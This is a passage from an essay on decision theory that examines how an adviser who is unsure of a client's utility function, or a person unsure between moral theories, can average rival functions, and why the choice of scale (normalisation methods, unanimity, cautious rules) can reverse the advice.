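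The theorem is correct, but it starts from a probability distribution over reward functions, which are lists of numbers, while the observer's credences are about preferences. Multiplying one list by 1,000 doesn't change the preferences it represents, but it gives that list far more influence on an average. The mean reward is therefore undefined until someone chooses one list to represent each possible preference, which fixes the units.

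Ramachandran and Amir make this choice when they choose a prior. One of their priors treats all rewards between −Rmax and Rmax as equally likely in every state, which puts every candidate function within the same limits. They point out that multiplying all the rewards by a constant after taking the mean does not change the best policy. However, multiplying only one candidate's rewards before taking the mean can change it. Schwarzer and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their training rewards come from a simulator, a source the adviser does not have.

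Noisy choices don't settle the units either. We saw with the islander that doubling every reward leaves her choices unchanged if the noise doubles too, and *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves the same result for choices among gambles. The observer can get a common unit from the islander's mistakes only by assuming that she would be equally reliable whichever reward function she had.

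Boutilier warned in 2003 that decisions based on expected expected utility are sensitive to how one represents each utility function. In Houlding's example, option A has a utility of 2 under one function and 1 under another, while option B has 4 and 0. With equal credence in the two functions, B has the higher average, 2 to 1.5. Tripling the second function doesn't change any preference it represents, but A then has the higher average, 2.5 to 2. Houlding calls functions commensurable if their units make it meaningful to compare a utility under one with a utility under another. Averaging requires commensurable functions, and being able to write both functions down doesn't guarantee that they are commensurable.

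### Opposite advice from the same credences

In the prize example, we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 for both the square root and the levelling-off function. This was harmless while we considered them separately, but if the adviser averages them, he assumes that 1 unit is worth the same under both. We call this scaling the data scale, because 1 unit is one of the outcomes in the client's observed choices. Setting the functions equal at 4 units would give the same scale, since both value 4 units twice as much as 1.

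He could instead set u(100) = 1 for both functions, which we can call the prize scale. To do so, he divides the square root by 10 and the levelling-off function by 2.1915. Each function still ranks every gamble as it did before, but the averages change:

| | 4 for sure, data scale | Gamble, data scale | 4 for sure, prize scale | Gamble, prize scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 2 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
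| Levelling-off | 2 | 1.10 | 0.913 | 0.5 |
| Average at 50% credence in each | 2 | 3.05 | 0.556 | 0.5 |

On the data scale, the gamble has the higher average, 3.05 to 2. On the prize scale, the sure 4 units have the higher average, 0.556 to 0.50. The adviser's evidence, his credences and his client's two possible sets of preferences are the same in both cases.

The advice changes because the scale determines how much the client can gain or lose under each function. On the data scale, she gains 3 by gambling if her utility follows the square root and loses 0.90 if it levels off, so the possible gain is more than three times the possible loss. On the prize scale, she gains 0.30 or loses 0.41, so the possible loss is larger.

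More confidence in one function would help, but how much the adviser needs also depends on the scale. Let p be his credence in the square root. On the data scale, the gamble is better when

5p + 1.096(1 − p) > 2, which means p > 0.232

On the prize scale, the gamble is worth 0.5 under both functions, so it is better when

0.5 > 0.2p + 0.913(1 − p), which means p > 0.579

On both scales, he should advise keeping the 4 units if his credence is below 0.232 and gambling if it is above 0.579. Between those values, including at credences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.55, his advice should depend on which scale he uses.

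The range would be wider still if we allowed other scales. Start from the data scale and multiply the levelling-off function by any positive number k. The gamble is then better when

3p > 0.904k(1 − p)

An adviser who is 99% confident in the square root should recommend the gamble on both scales considered so far, but if k is 330, he should recommend keeping the 4 units. If he is only 1% confident in the square root, dividing the levelling-off function by 30 is enough to make the gamble better. For any credence other than 0 or 1, some value of k will reverse the recommendation.

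Adding a constant to one function does not change how the options rank, because it adds the same amount to every option's average. As in Alice's case, changing the relative size of the units has the same effect as changing the credences. Moving from the data scale to the prize scale multiplies the levelling-off function by about 4.56 relative to the square root, so a 50% credence in each function on the prize scale leads to the same choices as an 18% credence in the square root on the data scale. A colleague who knows only that the adviser gives each function 50% can't work out what the adviser should recommend.

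The advice can change even when the values of k are not extreme. At even credence, the gamble narrowly wins if the adviser makes the two functions equal at 50 units, but the sure 4 units win if he makes them equal at 60. The client's choices among 0, 1 and 4 units give the adviser no reason to prefer 50 to 60.

### Two elephants and a human

The same reversal arises for people who are unsure how much different animals matter. Brian Tomasik, on the website Reducing Suffering, imagines that two elephants and one human are about to suffer temporary pain. We can press only one of two buttons, sparing either the human or both elephants. He supposes that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human, an outdated figure that he keeps for the sake of the example. We have 50% credence that every individual's pain matters equally and 50% that pain matters in proportion to the number of neurons.

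| | Individuals matter equally | Neurons matter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of sparing the elephants ÷ value of sparing the human | 2 | 1/2 | 1.25 |
| Value of sparing the human ÷ value of sparing the elephants | 1/2 | 2 | 1.25 |

We should spare the elephants if we use the human's pain as the unit of measurement, but the human if we use the elephants' pain. Tomasik says Carl Shulman suggested the comparison with the two envelopes problem to him in 2013.

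He then separates two kinds of case. In the first, we are certain that only pleasure matters, and that the amount of pleasure is the number of neurons firing per second in certain parts of the brain. We can create either one happy human or two happy elephants for a minute. We have studied human brains, so we know the human's pleasure would be 1 in some unit. We know less about elephants, and think the pleasure of the two together is equally likely to be 1/2 or 2. Creating the elephants has an expected value of 1.25, compared with 1 for the human, so we should create the elephants.

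We could still calculate that the human has on average 1.25 times as much pleasure as the elephants. But this repeats the mistake in the envelope argument, because the unit, the elephants' pleasure, is four times as large in one case as in the other.

Now suppose we know all about both brains but have two utility functions. Under one, the two elephants matter half as much as the human, and under the other they matter twice as much. If we give the human a value of 1 under both, the elephants again have the higher average value, 1.25 to 1. But we could multiply the first function by 1,000, which would change nothing for someone who was certain of it. The human would then average 500.5 and the elephants 251. Tomasik concludes that we can solve the problem when we are unsure of the facts under a single utility function, but not when we are unsure which utility function to use.

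His factual case is easy because we already know the human's pleasure. If we had studied neither brain, we would need to know how likely each pair of measurements was, just as the player who has opened an envelope needs a prior over the sums. Still, both measurements would be in neurons firing per second, and a scientist could in principle make them. But we could not learn how to compare the two utility functions by measuring the brains.

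The client's preference in the prize example is an unknown fact about her, but that isn't enough to put the example among the cases that have a solution. If her utility follows the square root, 100 units are worth ten times as much to her as 1 unit, and if it levels off, they are worth 2.19 times as much. These ratios are compatible with 100 units being worth more to her in the first case, as the data scale assumes, or with 1 unit being worth less, as the prize scale assumes. There might be a fact about which is right if utility were an amount of pleasure, as Bentham and Mill thought, but there isn't if it only represents her preferences among gambles.

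Tomasik quotes a 2013 example by the writer AlexMennen that shows the same thing without assuming anything about the shape of a utility function. Someone prefers C to B and B to A. She gives equal credence to two possibilities: her preference for C over A is either twice or ten times as strong as her preference for B over A. She can choose B for certain or a lottery with a 20% chance of C and an 80% chance of A. If A is set to 0 and B to 1, the lottery has the higher expected utility, 1.2 compared with 1. If A is set to 0 and C to 1, B has the higher expected utility, 0.3 compared with 0.2.

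### Why the envelopes are easier

In the envelope problem, we can show that the unit varies because we can also measure it in dollars. With the elephants and the human, we have no equivalent measure. We can't check whether sparing the human is worth more under one moral view than under the other, so we can't say which of the two calculations uses a unit that varies.

Economists who add up different people's utilities have long had to decide how the units compare. Tomasik argues that averaging rival utility functions is the same problem in another form. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) quote Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 remark that we seem to have no "outside thing" that both people could measure. Caradonna and Raines count people's utilities as comparable exactly when they are in a common unit.

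In reply to Chris_Leong's question about apples, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant described someone who thinks it equally likely that a human life is worth the same as a chicken's or a million times as much. If she gives a human life a value of 1 in both cases, a human life is worth about twice as much as a chicken's on average. If she gives a chicken's life a value of 1 instead, a human life is worth about 500,000 times as much. Another reader of Chris_Leong's post suggested that she could avoid this dependence on the unit if she could say how much money she would pay to save a human life in each case. Garrabrant replied that this just makes the dollar the unit, and that one could equally ask how many chickens she would kill to save a human.

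In a footnote to his 2002 paper, Boutilier admits that averaging utility functions requires "calibration assumptions", and suggests that worried readers think of utility as a monetary value. This is reasonable for many of the decisions people might leave to software. If a customer is choosing between two phones and could spend the difference in price on something else, an extra dollar is probably worth about the same to her whichever phone she likes better. But for convenience, Boutilier himself gives the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. In the prize example, this convention gives the prize scale, on which an adviser with even credence would recommend keeping the 4 units.

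Money can't fix the relative scale of the two functions in the prize example, because the value of an extra unit falls at different rates under them. The adviser could decide that a unit of money is worth the same under both, but he would have to choose which unit. If he chooses the first, he gets the data scale and should recommend the gamble at even credence. If he chooses the hundredth, he has to multiply the levelling-off function by about 8 × 10^24, because an extra unit is worth almost nothing under that function to someone who already has 99. He should then recommend keeping the 4 units even if he is 99.9999% confident in the square root.

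## Can rival utility functions be put on a common scale?

The adviser in the prize example doesn't know how many units of the levelling-off function equal one unit of the square root. If he did, he could average the two functions and advise his client. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, point out that averaging requires comparing only the units of rival functions, not their absolute levels. They assume that such comparisons are possible and leave their justification to others.

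Most attempts to put rival utility functions on a common scale come from philosophers who write about moral uncertainty, where someone divides her credence between moral theories. The same mathematics applies to an adviser who divides his credence between guesses at a client's preferences.

### Outcomes that count the same under every function

If two outcomes differ in value by the same amount under every candidate utility function, that difference can serve as the common unit. Using such a pair is the simplest way to make an average of the functions meaningful. Boutilier used the axioms of decision theory to examine when averaging utility functions leads to sensible decisions.

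On the prize scale, for example, the unit is the difference in utility between 100 units of money and nothing. Keeping the 4 units averages 0.556 on this scale, so it is as good as a 56% chance of 100, which is better than the gamble's 50% chance. This calculation assumes that the prize is worth the same to the client whichever function is hers, and her choices give no evidence for that. It is persuasive because it seems to compare only chances of the same prize.

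When two moral theories are put on a common scale by matching their values at one outcome, the choice of outcome can determine which theory guides decisions. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism by that sum divided by the number of people. The two give the same value to a world with one person, so it seems natural to match them there. On that scale, an extra unit of wellbeing for one person in a world of 8 billion is worth 1 under the total view and one eight-billionth under the average view. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, conclude that even someone who gives much more credence to the average view should then follow the total view in almost every real decision about population. If she matched the theories at a world of 10^100 people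 instead, she would nearly always follow the average view.

In their other example, the shared outcome is more plausible but the result is worse. Someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a view on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. Both views value saving lives, so she lets a life saved count the same under each. Maximizing expected value then requires her to refuse to tell a lie that would save a billion people.

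Sometimes there is a good reason to assume that rival utility functions value something equally, such as an extra dollar for the customer choosing between two phones. Dietrich and Jabarian suggest that comparisons are easier to justify between theories of a similar type, such as egalitarian theories that differ only in how bad they take inequality to be. Two such theories could plausibly assign the same value to any population in which everyone is equally well off. The prize functions also seem similar, since both describe a cautious person who likes money. But extra money loses value at different rates under the two functions, so no sum of money can serve as the common reference point that equal populations provide for the egalitarian theories.

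In a comment on Stuart Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a reader proposes making an extra dollar worth the same under every theory at the chooser's present level of spending. This avoids arguments about outcomes that will never happen. One problem the reader sees is that a theory under which dollars hardly matter would get an enormous weight, though using a small share of everything one owns as the unit, instead of a dollar, could reduce this risk.

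The other problem arises if the value of spending on a cause is the logarithm of the amount spent. An extra dollar is then worth 1/m when spending is m, so making it worth 1 means multiplying the whole function by m. A cause that receives less money therefore gets less weight in the next decision, and its budget can shrink towards zero. The reader concludes that the method is reasonable for learning a person's values but not for moral uncertainty.

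### A unit known from experience

Suppose someone can protect either one human or 100 hens from the same injury. She gives equal credence to two theories of pain. Under one, a hen's pain is as bad as a human's. Under the other, pain is proportional to the number of neurons, and we can suppose that a hen has 1/400 as many as a human. If she gives the human's pain a value of 1 under both theories, a hen's pain averages about 0.5, and she should protect the hens. If she instead gives the hen's pain a value of 1 under both, a human's averages 200.5, and she should protect the human. This is the same reversal as with the elephants, but there is an argument for preferring the first calculation.

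She has felt pain, and a burn would hurt her just as much if she learned that human brains have fewer neurons than she had thought, or that some other theory of consciousness was true. The theories are attempts to explain pain like hers, so she can hold its badness fixed while she considers them. She is then uncertain only about how much of the same thing happens in a hen, which is a question of fact. She is like the scientist who has studied human brains but not elephants'.

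One reply is that the theories may also differ about the human baseline. A person knows from experience how her pains compare, for instance that a burn is ten times as bad as a stubbed toe, and both theories can be made to fit that ratio. Suppose the theories agree about the hen but differ about what a larger brain adds. A human then suffers 400 times as much under the neuron theory as under the other, and the second calculation is the right one. Feeling a burn can't rule this out, because neither theory predicts an absolute amount of pain.

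The reply makes sense only if pain has an amount beyond how it feels. In that case, she could have reasons to expect more of it in humans under one theory than under the other. Otherwise, the factor of 400 corresponds to nothing in her experience, and she does better to hold her own pain fixed. The argument from experience therefore seems strong when the rival theories explain the same feeling and value it for how it feels.

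It is much weaker when the rivals disagree about what has value. Suppose she thinks relieving a headache is equally likely to be half or twice as important as respecting someone's wish to be left alone. Whichever of the two she uses as the unit, the other is worth 1.25 units on average. She has had headaches and has wanted to be left alone, but that experience does not tell her which value to hold fixed.

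The client in the prize example could use the argument if utility were an amount of felt satisfaction. She has presumably had 1 unit to spend before, but perhaps never 100, so she could hold fixed the satisfaction from 1 unit and treat the satisfaction from 100 as unknown. That would give her the data scale and a reason to gamble. But if her utility function only represents her preferences among gambles, she has no such amount to hold fixed.

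### How reliably she chooses

When choices are noisy, another possible unit is the log-odds of choosing one option over another. For the islander, the log-odds equalled the difference in value divided by the temperature τ. Suppose the client, offered either 4 units or 1, carelessly takes the 1 about 12% of the time. The log-odds of her choosing 4 are then log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. On the data scale, the value of 4 units exceeds the value of 1 unit by exactly 1 under both candidate functions, so τ is one half under both.

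An adviser who measures both functions in log-odds therefore arrives at the data scale and recommends the gamble when both functions are equally credible. Functions that fit the same noisy choices equally well agree about the log-odds of those choices, so on this scale they match wherever there are data and can differ elsewhere. Averaging an ensemble of reward models, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, relies on the same unit, because reward models are trained on the same kind of noisy choices.

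As with the islander, this unit is common to both functions only if the client's choices would be equally reliable under each. An adviser who prefers the prize scale can deny that they would be. He multiplies the levelling-off function by 4.56 relative to the square root, and supposes that her choices are also 4.56 times as noisy if her utility levels off. Her record fits his account just as well, and so would any further choices among 0, 1 and 4 units.

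How reliably people choose the option they prefer may also be a poor measure of how much the choice matters to them. A patient may pick the worse of two surgeons 40% of the time and the tea she likes less only 1% of the time, although the choice of surgeon matters far more to her. The log-odds of her choices reflect how easily she can tell the options apart as well as how much she cares. If one person picks the answer she prefers in 95% of comparisons and another does so in 70%, the first person's preference comes out three and a half times as strong, even if the second was less reliable only because she was tired.

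### Giving each theory an equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues look for a scale in the shape of the functions themselves. They want theories with equal credence to have equal influence over the chooser's decisions, which they call the principle of equal say. Their preferred method takes the values that a function gives to a set of options, with mean m and standard deviation σ, and replaces each value by

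(value − m) / σ

One method rescales each utility function by subtracting its mean across the options and dividing by its standard deviation, σ. Statisticians call the result a z-score. Every function then has the same variance, and the chooser averages the rescaled functions, weighting each by her credence in it. If a function makes all the options equally good, σ is zero and she can't divide by it, but she can leave that function as it is because it doesn't affect her choice.

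They give two main arguments for using the variance. The first is that a theory that values every option equally has no influence, and a theory has more influence the further its values are from such a uniform list. Suppose one theory values two options at −4 and 1, and another values them at 3 and 4. The nearest uniform lists are −1.5 for both options and 3.5 for both. The straight-line distances to these lists are 3.54 and 0.71, so the first theory has five times as much influence before rescaling. For a fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation.

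Other ways of measuring distance lead to other methods. If we use the largest gap for any single option, we should equalise the range from worst to best. If we add up the gaps, we should equalise the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think ordinary distance is the most natural measure but do not claim that this settles which method to use.

Their second argument borrows from the theory of voting. They consider a chooser who becomes very slightly more confident in a theory, when we know nothing about the rest of her credences. The chance that this changes her choice between two options is proportional to d, the gap between those options under the theory. If her choice does change, it improves by d on the theory's own scale. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to d², and making its average over all pairs of options equal across theories makes their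 variances equal. If we counted only the chance of changing her choice, we would equalise the average of d instead.

They also reject the older method of equalising the range, using the case of Sophie. She has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in an absolutist theory that classes nearly every option as either permissible or forbidden. A murderer at her door is looking for her family. If both theories are given the same range, lying to him is as bad under the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into agony is under the utilitarian one, so she should tell him the truth. Equalising the variance reduces the problem, because a theory that puts its options at two extremes has a large variance for its range, so its values are scaled down more.

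Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raise the objection that we owe fairness to people, not to theories, and that if little is at stake under some theory, an accurate scale should show that. They answer that equal say may still be a good rule for making decisions, whether or not it describes how the theories really compare.

### When the set of options changes

With two options, as in the prize example, rescaling makes the difference between them 2 under every function. At even credence, the gamble is better by 2 under the square root and worse by 2 under the levelling-off function, so the options tie. At any other credence, the adviser should follow the more probable function, regardless of how much she stood to gain or lose under each before rescaling.

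Adding options that she would never choose breaks the tie, and which way it breaks depends on the option:

| Options | For the gamble (square root) | Against it (levelling-off) | Advice at even credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for sure; gamble | 2 | 2 | tie |
| The same, and nothing | 1.46 | 1.11 | gamble |
| 4 for sure; gamble; 1 for sure | 1.77 | 2.01 | keep the 4 |
| The same, with 4 for sure listed twice | 2.00 | 1.89 | gamble |

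If she may also walk away with nothing, the adviser should recommend the gamble. If that option is replaced by taking 1 unit, which is worse than 4 under both functions, he should recommend keeping the 4. If the 4 units are then offered in cash or by cheque, and she doesn't care which, he should recommend the gamble again. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects to variance normalisation because adding a duplicate of an existing option shouldn't affect what someone ought to do.

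Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would not apply their method in this way. They call it the narrow form, because it rescales the functions afresh for each decision, and they prove that every narrow method of this kind can go round in circles. Suppose someone has credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in three theories, which value options A, B and C as follows:

| | Credence 0.4 | Credence 0.3 | Credence 0.3 |
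|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When she compares two options at a time, she chooses the one favored by theories with more total credence. She chooses B over A with a total credence of 0.7, C over B with 0.7, and A over C with 0.6. The narrow form also prevents any decision from having higher stakes under one theory than under another, although a utilitarian might consider a lie a small matter and a follower of Kant might consider it a grave one.

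They therefore prefer a broad form, which rescales each function once, over all the options the chooser might ever face. It weights each option by her "fundamental prior", the probability she would give it before learning anything about the world. Adding an option to today's choice then does not change the scale.

In the prize example, the advice would depend on the sums in that prior. Suppose the possible options are sure sums of money, with every amount from zero up to some limit equally likely. If the limit is 4 units, the rescaled difference is 6.4 for the gamble under the square root and 1.6 against it under the levelling-off function. If the limit is 100 units, the differences are 1.3 for and 4.6 against. At even credence, the advice switches from taking the gamble to keeping the 4 units when the limit passes about 26 units. Nothing in the client's preferences determines the right limit,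 and it seems odd that she should keep her 4 units because she might have faced choices between larger sums.

Gustafsson finds it implausible that what someone should do now depends on the priors she once had. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that people would often have little idea where an option falls among all possible options. They say they are looking for a criterion of what is right, and that finding a usable procedure is a separate question. This is a fair defence of the criterion but little help to an adviser who needs a number.

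### Armstrong's search for a general method

Armstrong worked with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord on the same problem and came to a less confident conclusion. He computes the expected utility, under each function, of every policy (complete plan of action) that an agent could follow. He then compares five quantities that a method could equalise across the functions: the difference in expected utility between the worst and best policies, between the average and the best, and between the worst and the average, the variance, and the average difference between two policies.

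Armstrong favours equalising the distance from the average policy to the best, because moving from a random outcome to the best one is roughly an agent's purpose. But this method treats a utility function and its exact reverse differently. Equalising the distance from worst to best, which he calls the dumbest method, has the most good formal properties. It is the only one of the five methods that never changes when someone adds a copy of an existing policy. With this method the adviser would have ignored the choice between cash and a cheque, though adding "nothing" or "1 unit" as an option would still have changed his advice.

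Armstrong's main worry about the variance is that it is sensitive to irrelevant information. Suppose that an agent will face one of two situations with equal chances. One utility function depends only on what she does in the first situation, the other only on what she does in the second, and in each case one action is worth 1 and the other 0. The two functions have the same variance. Now suppose she also sees, in the first situation only, whether a distant star looks slightly red or slightly blue, though the colour matters to neither function. She then has more policies available, because her action can depend on the colour. Some of them take the better action for one colour and the worse action for the other, so the first function's expected utilities are closer together. Its standard deviation falls by a factor of 1.41, and rescaling gives it 1.41 times as much weight as before.

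Equalising the range avoids this, but it is the method under which Sophie told the murderer the truth. A reader of Armstrong's essay adds that, under this method, the best and worst things an agent could possibly do determine her behaviour, even if she would never do them. Each method fails in some important case, and Armstrong says that in a sense the work failed, because none of the five methods was better than the rest in every way.

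### Doing worse by every theory

Gustafsson's main objection concerns a series of decisions. Someone has equal credence in two moral theories, T1 and T2. She is about to read a new argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6, and she doesn't yet know which. Her options afterwards depend on what she reads:

| | Value under T1 | Value under T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Argument favours T1: go up | 5 | 1 |
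| Argument favours T1: go down | 4 | 4 |
| Argument favours T2: go up | 1 | 5 |
| Argument favours T2: go down | 4 | 4 |

If she applies variance normalisation to the two options, she follows the more probable theory and goes up whichever theory the argument favours. She can calculate the expected value of this plan before she reads the argument. If T1 is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour it, so going up is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while going down is worth 4. The figures under T2 are the same. Her plan is therefore worse than going down whichever theory is true, and she can work this out without comparing the theories.

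The objection applies equally to range normalisation within each decision and to following the theory one finds most probable. Gustafsson also gives a longer case in which a separate chance event determines her options, since it may seem odd for them to depend on what she reads. In that case, the same methods lead to a plan worth 5.3 under each theory when another plan is worth 6.

Any fixed exchange rate between the theories prevents this. Suppose one unit of T2 always counts as k units of T1. After an argument for T1, going up gains 0.6 × 1 and loses 0.4 × 3k, so she should do it only if k is below 0.5. After an argument for T2, going up gains 0.6k and loses 0.4 × 3, so she should do it only if k is above 2. No value of k leads her to go up in both cases.

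The broad form of variance normalisation also passes this test, because a fixed prior yields a fixed rate. One could instead rescale the functions over all the plans available at the start. Gustafsson rejects this because options that are no longer possible would then affect what the agent should do, and because there is no reason to treat the starting point as special. He concludes that maximising expected moral value with an arbitrary but fixed rate might still be the best approach, unless rationality requires certainty about morality.

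### Is the scale discovered or stipulated?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three purposes that a method like variance normalisation could serve. It could describe how theories really compare, deliberately depart from that comparison (for instance, to stop theories with enormous stakes from dominating), or supply a scale where no real comparison exists. They do not choose between these purposes, and they disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say is relevant to how the theories really compare.

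In the prize example, giving the two utility functions equal say is best understood as a stipulation, and not an attractive one. The functions are guesses about one woman's preferences, and she gains nothing from her adviser being fair to his guesses. He can measure the noise in her choices, but he has to stipulate that equal reliability means equal value. A shared outcome can let us discover a common scale rather than stipulate one if there is independent evidence that the uncertainty doesn't affect that outcome's value, as with the phone customer's extra dollar. Experience has the best claim to reveal a scale, but only if utility is something the client feels.

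Some philosophers hold that there is a universal scale of moral value, on which every theory already has a place. Gustafsson argues that this would not solve the problem, because there would then be many versions of utilitarianism that rank all options and gambles identically but differ in how much everything matters. The usual arguments for utilitarianism don't support any of these versions over the others, so dividing one's credence between them would be as arbitrary as choosing an exchange rate between theories.

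Another approach starts from a person's overall judgements about what to do when she is uncertain between theories. If those judgements obey the axioms of expected utility and never favour an option that is worse under every theory, they imply a set of exchange rates. But many sets of judgements meet these conditions, and they lead to different choices. A person who already has such judgements can work out her rates from them, but she wanted the rates to help her make those judgements in the first place.

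In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord choose a method according to which comparisons between theories are possible. By default they use a form of expected-value maximisation across theories, and they apply other rules where that expectation isn't well defined. This seems right as a general policy, and it means an adviser should say which kind of case he thinks he is in.

In the prize example, if he uses one scale for all his client's decisions, he will at least not lead her into a plan that is worse under both functions. But he could be equally consistent with the data scale or the prize scale, so he can't use consistency to decide whether she should gamble.

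## How can one choose without a common scale?

An adviser who can't justify any common scale could use a decision rule that doesn't need one. Under the simplest such rule, unanimity, the adviser recommends one option over another only if it has the higher expected utility under every candidate function. Rescaling a function never changes which of two options is better under it, so a unanimous ranking is the same on every scale.

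### What all the candidates agree on

Requiring unanimity, meaning that an option must be better under both functions, would settle some versions of the prize example. If the chance of winning 100 units were 95%, the gamble would be better under both, and if it were 10%, keeping the 4 units would be. But the functions rank the options differently whenever the chance is between 20% and about 91%. The client's chance is 50%, so the adviser cannot recommend either option under this rule.

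Economists also use unanimity to describe people who can't compare some of their options. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed completeness, which means that a person faced with any two gambles either prefers one or is indifferent. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed what follows without this assumption, a result that Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, restate and build on. Suppose someone's preferences are transitive, continuous and satisfy independence, so that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble in the same proportions doesn't change which she prefers. Then there is a set W of utility functions such that, for any gambles p and q,

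she finds p at least as good as q exactly when EU(p) ≥ EU(q) under every function in W

If we give each function a value of 0 for the worst prize and 1 for the best, her preferences determine W almost completely. We can still add averages of functions already in W without changing the preferences it represents, because an option that is better under two functions is also better under any average of them. For the same reason, an option that is better under every candidate function has the higher average whatever scales and credences we use. When candidates with nonzero credence disagree, the scale can determine which option has the higher average, as in the prize example.

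The adviser uses a set of functions because he doesn't know which one is his client's. The theorem shows that the same set could instead describe a client who has no single function and can't compare the gamble with the 4 units. In that case, the adviser has nothing more to learn about the client's preferences.

Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. If the client were indifferent between the gamble and 4 units, she would prefer 4.5 units to the gamble. But the two functions still rank 4.5 units and the gamble differently. The 4.5 units have a utility of 2.12 under the square root and 2.05 under the levelling-off function, compared with 5 and 1.10 for the gamble. An adviser who treats such pairs as interchangeable might let her swap 4.5 units for the gamble, and later swap the gamble for 4 units. Neither swap is worse under both functions, but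 together they leave her with half a unit less. To prevent this, he has to keep track of what she has already given up.

When there are more options, unanimity can at least rule some out. Wilson and Marinescu (2020), in *An axiomatic framework for influence diagram computation with partially ordered preferences*, consider decisions that affect money, health, the environment and reputation. They argue that putting these on one scale may require "essentially arbitrary choices". Their algorithm instead finds the expected utilities that no available plan improves on.

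Comparing options in pairs can fail to rule out an option that is never the best. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, study the parallel case where we know the utilities but not the probabilities. One bet pays 1 if some event happens, a second pays 1 if it doesn't, and a third option pays 0.4 either way. The probability of the event is between 25% and 75%. No option beats another at every probability in this range, so pairwise comparison keeps all three. But the third is never the best, because at least one of the two bets always has an expected value of 0.5 or more. A stricter rule, E-admissibility, removes the third because it keeps only options that are best at some probability in the range.

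The adviser can use the same idea without a common scale. Suppose his client could also have a 70% chance of 12 units, which has an expected utility of 2.42 under the square root and 1.53 under the levelling-off function. Neither of her original options is better under both functions. But if she kept the 4 units with a probability of 80% and otherwise gambled, her expected utilities would be 2.60 and 1.82. Both are higher, so he can rule out the new option, which leaves the original two.

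### Worst cases and regrets

Two rules are popular with people who want to be careful. The worst-case rule picks the option whose lowest expected utility under any candidate is highest. The regret rule asks how far each option falls short of the best option under each candidate, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. Neither rule uses credences or averages over the candidates, so it may seem that neither needs a common scale. But both compare a number from one function with a number from another:

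| | 4 for sure, data scale | Gamble, data scale | 4 for sure, prize scale | Gamble, prize scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected utility | 2 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Largest regret | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The worst-case rule recommends the 4 units on the data scale and the gamble on the prize scale. The regret rule recommends the opposite option on each scale.

The worst-case rule is even more sensitive to the scale than an average, because it also depends on the zero points. If the adviser adds 10 to the levelling-off function on the data scale, the lowest values become 2 for the 4 units and 5 for the gamble, and the advice changes. Eisenstein and colleagues faced this problem when they took the lowest of five reward models' scores.

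The regret rule doesn't have this problem, since it uses only differences. But with two options and two candidates, it always agrees with an average that gives the candidates equal credence, so the adviser learns nothing more from it than from averaging. The gamble has the higher average exactly when its possible gain is larger than its possible loss, which is also when it has the smaller regret.

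### Measuring caution in money

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe a cautious rule that doesn't need a common scale. For each candidate function, they find the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure sum that is exactly as good as the gamble, and they value the gamble at the lowest of these sums. Rescaling a function doesn't change its certainty equivalent. A 50% chance of 100 units is as good as 25 units for sure under the square root, and as good as 1.14 under the levelling-off function. Since 1.14 is less than 4, the adviser should recommend keeping the 4 units.

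One cautious rule ranks gambles by their lowest certainty equivalent across the candidate functions. A sure sum is its own certainty equivalent under every function, so this caution never lowers its value. When one option is a sure sum, the rule is therefore to take the gamble only if every candidate favours it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues summarise this as "when in doubt, go with certainty", and prove that ranking by lowest certainty equivalents is the only way to extend a unanimous ranking to all gambles with certainty as the default.

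They offer the rule as a description of how people choose. In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80% of 95 people preferred 3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000. More than half of the participants made that choice and also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance divided by four, so no single utility function fits both choices, but the cautious rule with two functions does. In *Caution and Reference Effects* (2022), the same economists use people's uncertainty about their own utility functions to explain loss aversion and reluctance to part with what they own.

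The rule's advice can change awkwardly depending on when the adviser has to commit the client to an answer. Suppose there is only a 20% chance that she will get the offer, and he has to commit her beforehand. He must choose between a 20% chance of 4 units and a 10% chance of 100. Their lowest certainty equivalents are 0.16 and 0.17, so under the rule he should commit her to the gamble. If he could wait until the offer came, he should tell her to keep the 4 units. Neither candidate function gives him a reason to treat the two situations differently.

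The rule also makes his advice more timid as he considers more functions. If he allowed for every u(100) that fits her choices, the rule would have him tell her to turn down even a 99% chance of 100 units, since the 4 would be better under a function with u(100) = 2.01. To avoid this, he would have to exclude the functions he finds too improbable, but the rule gives him no way to decide how improbable is too improbable, because it doesn't use his credences.

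### Bargaining between candidates

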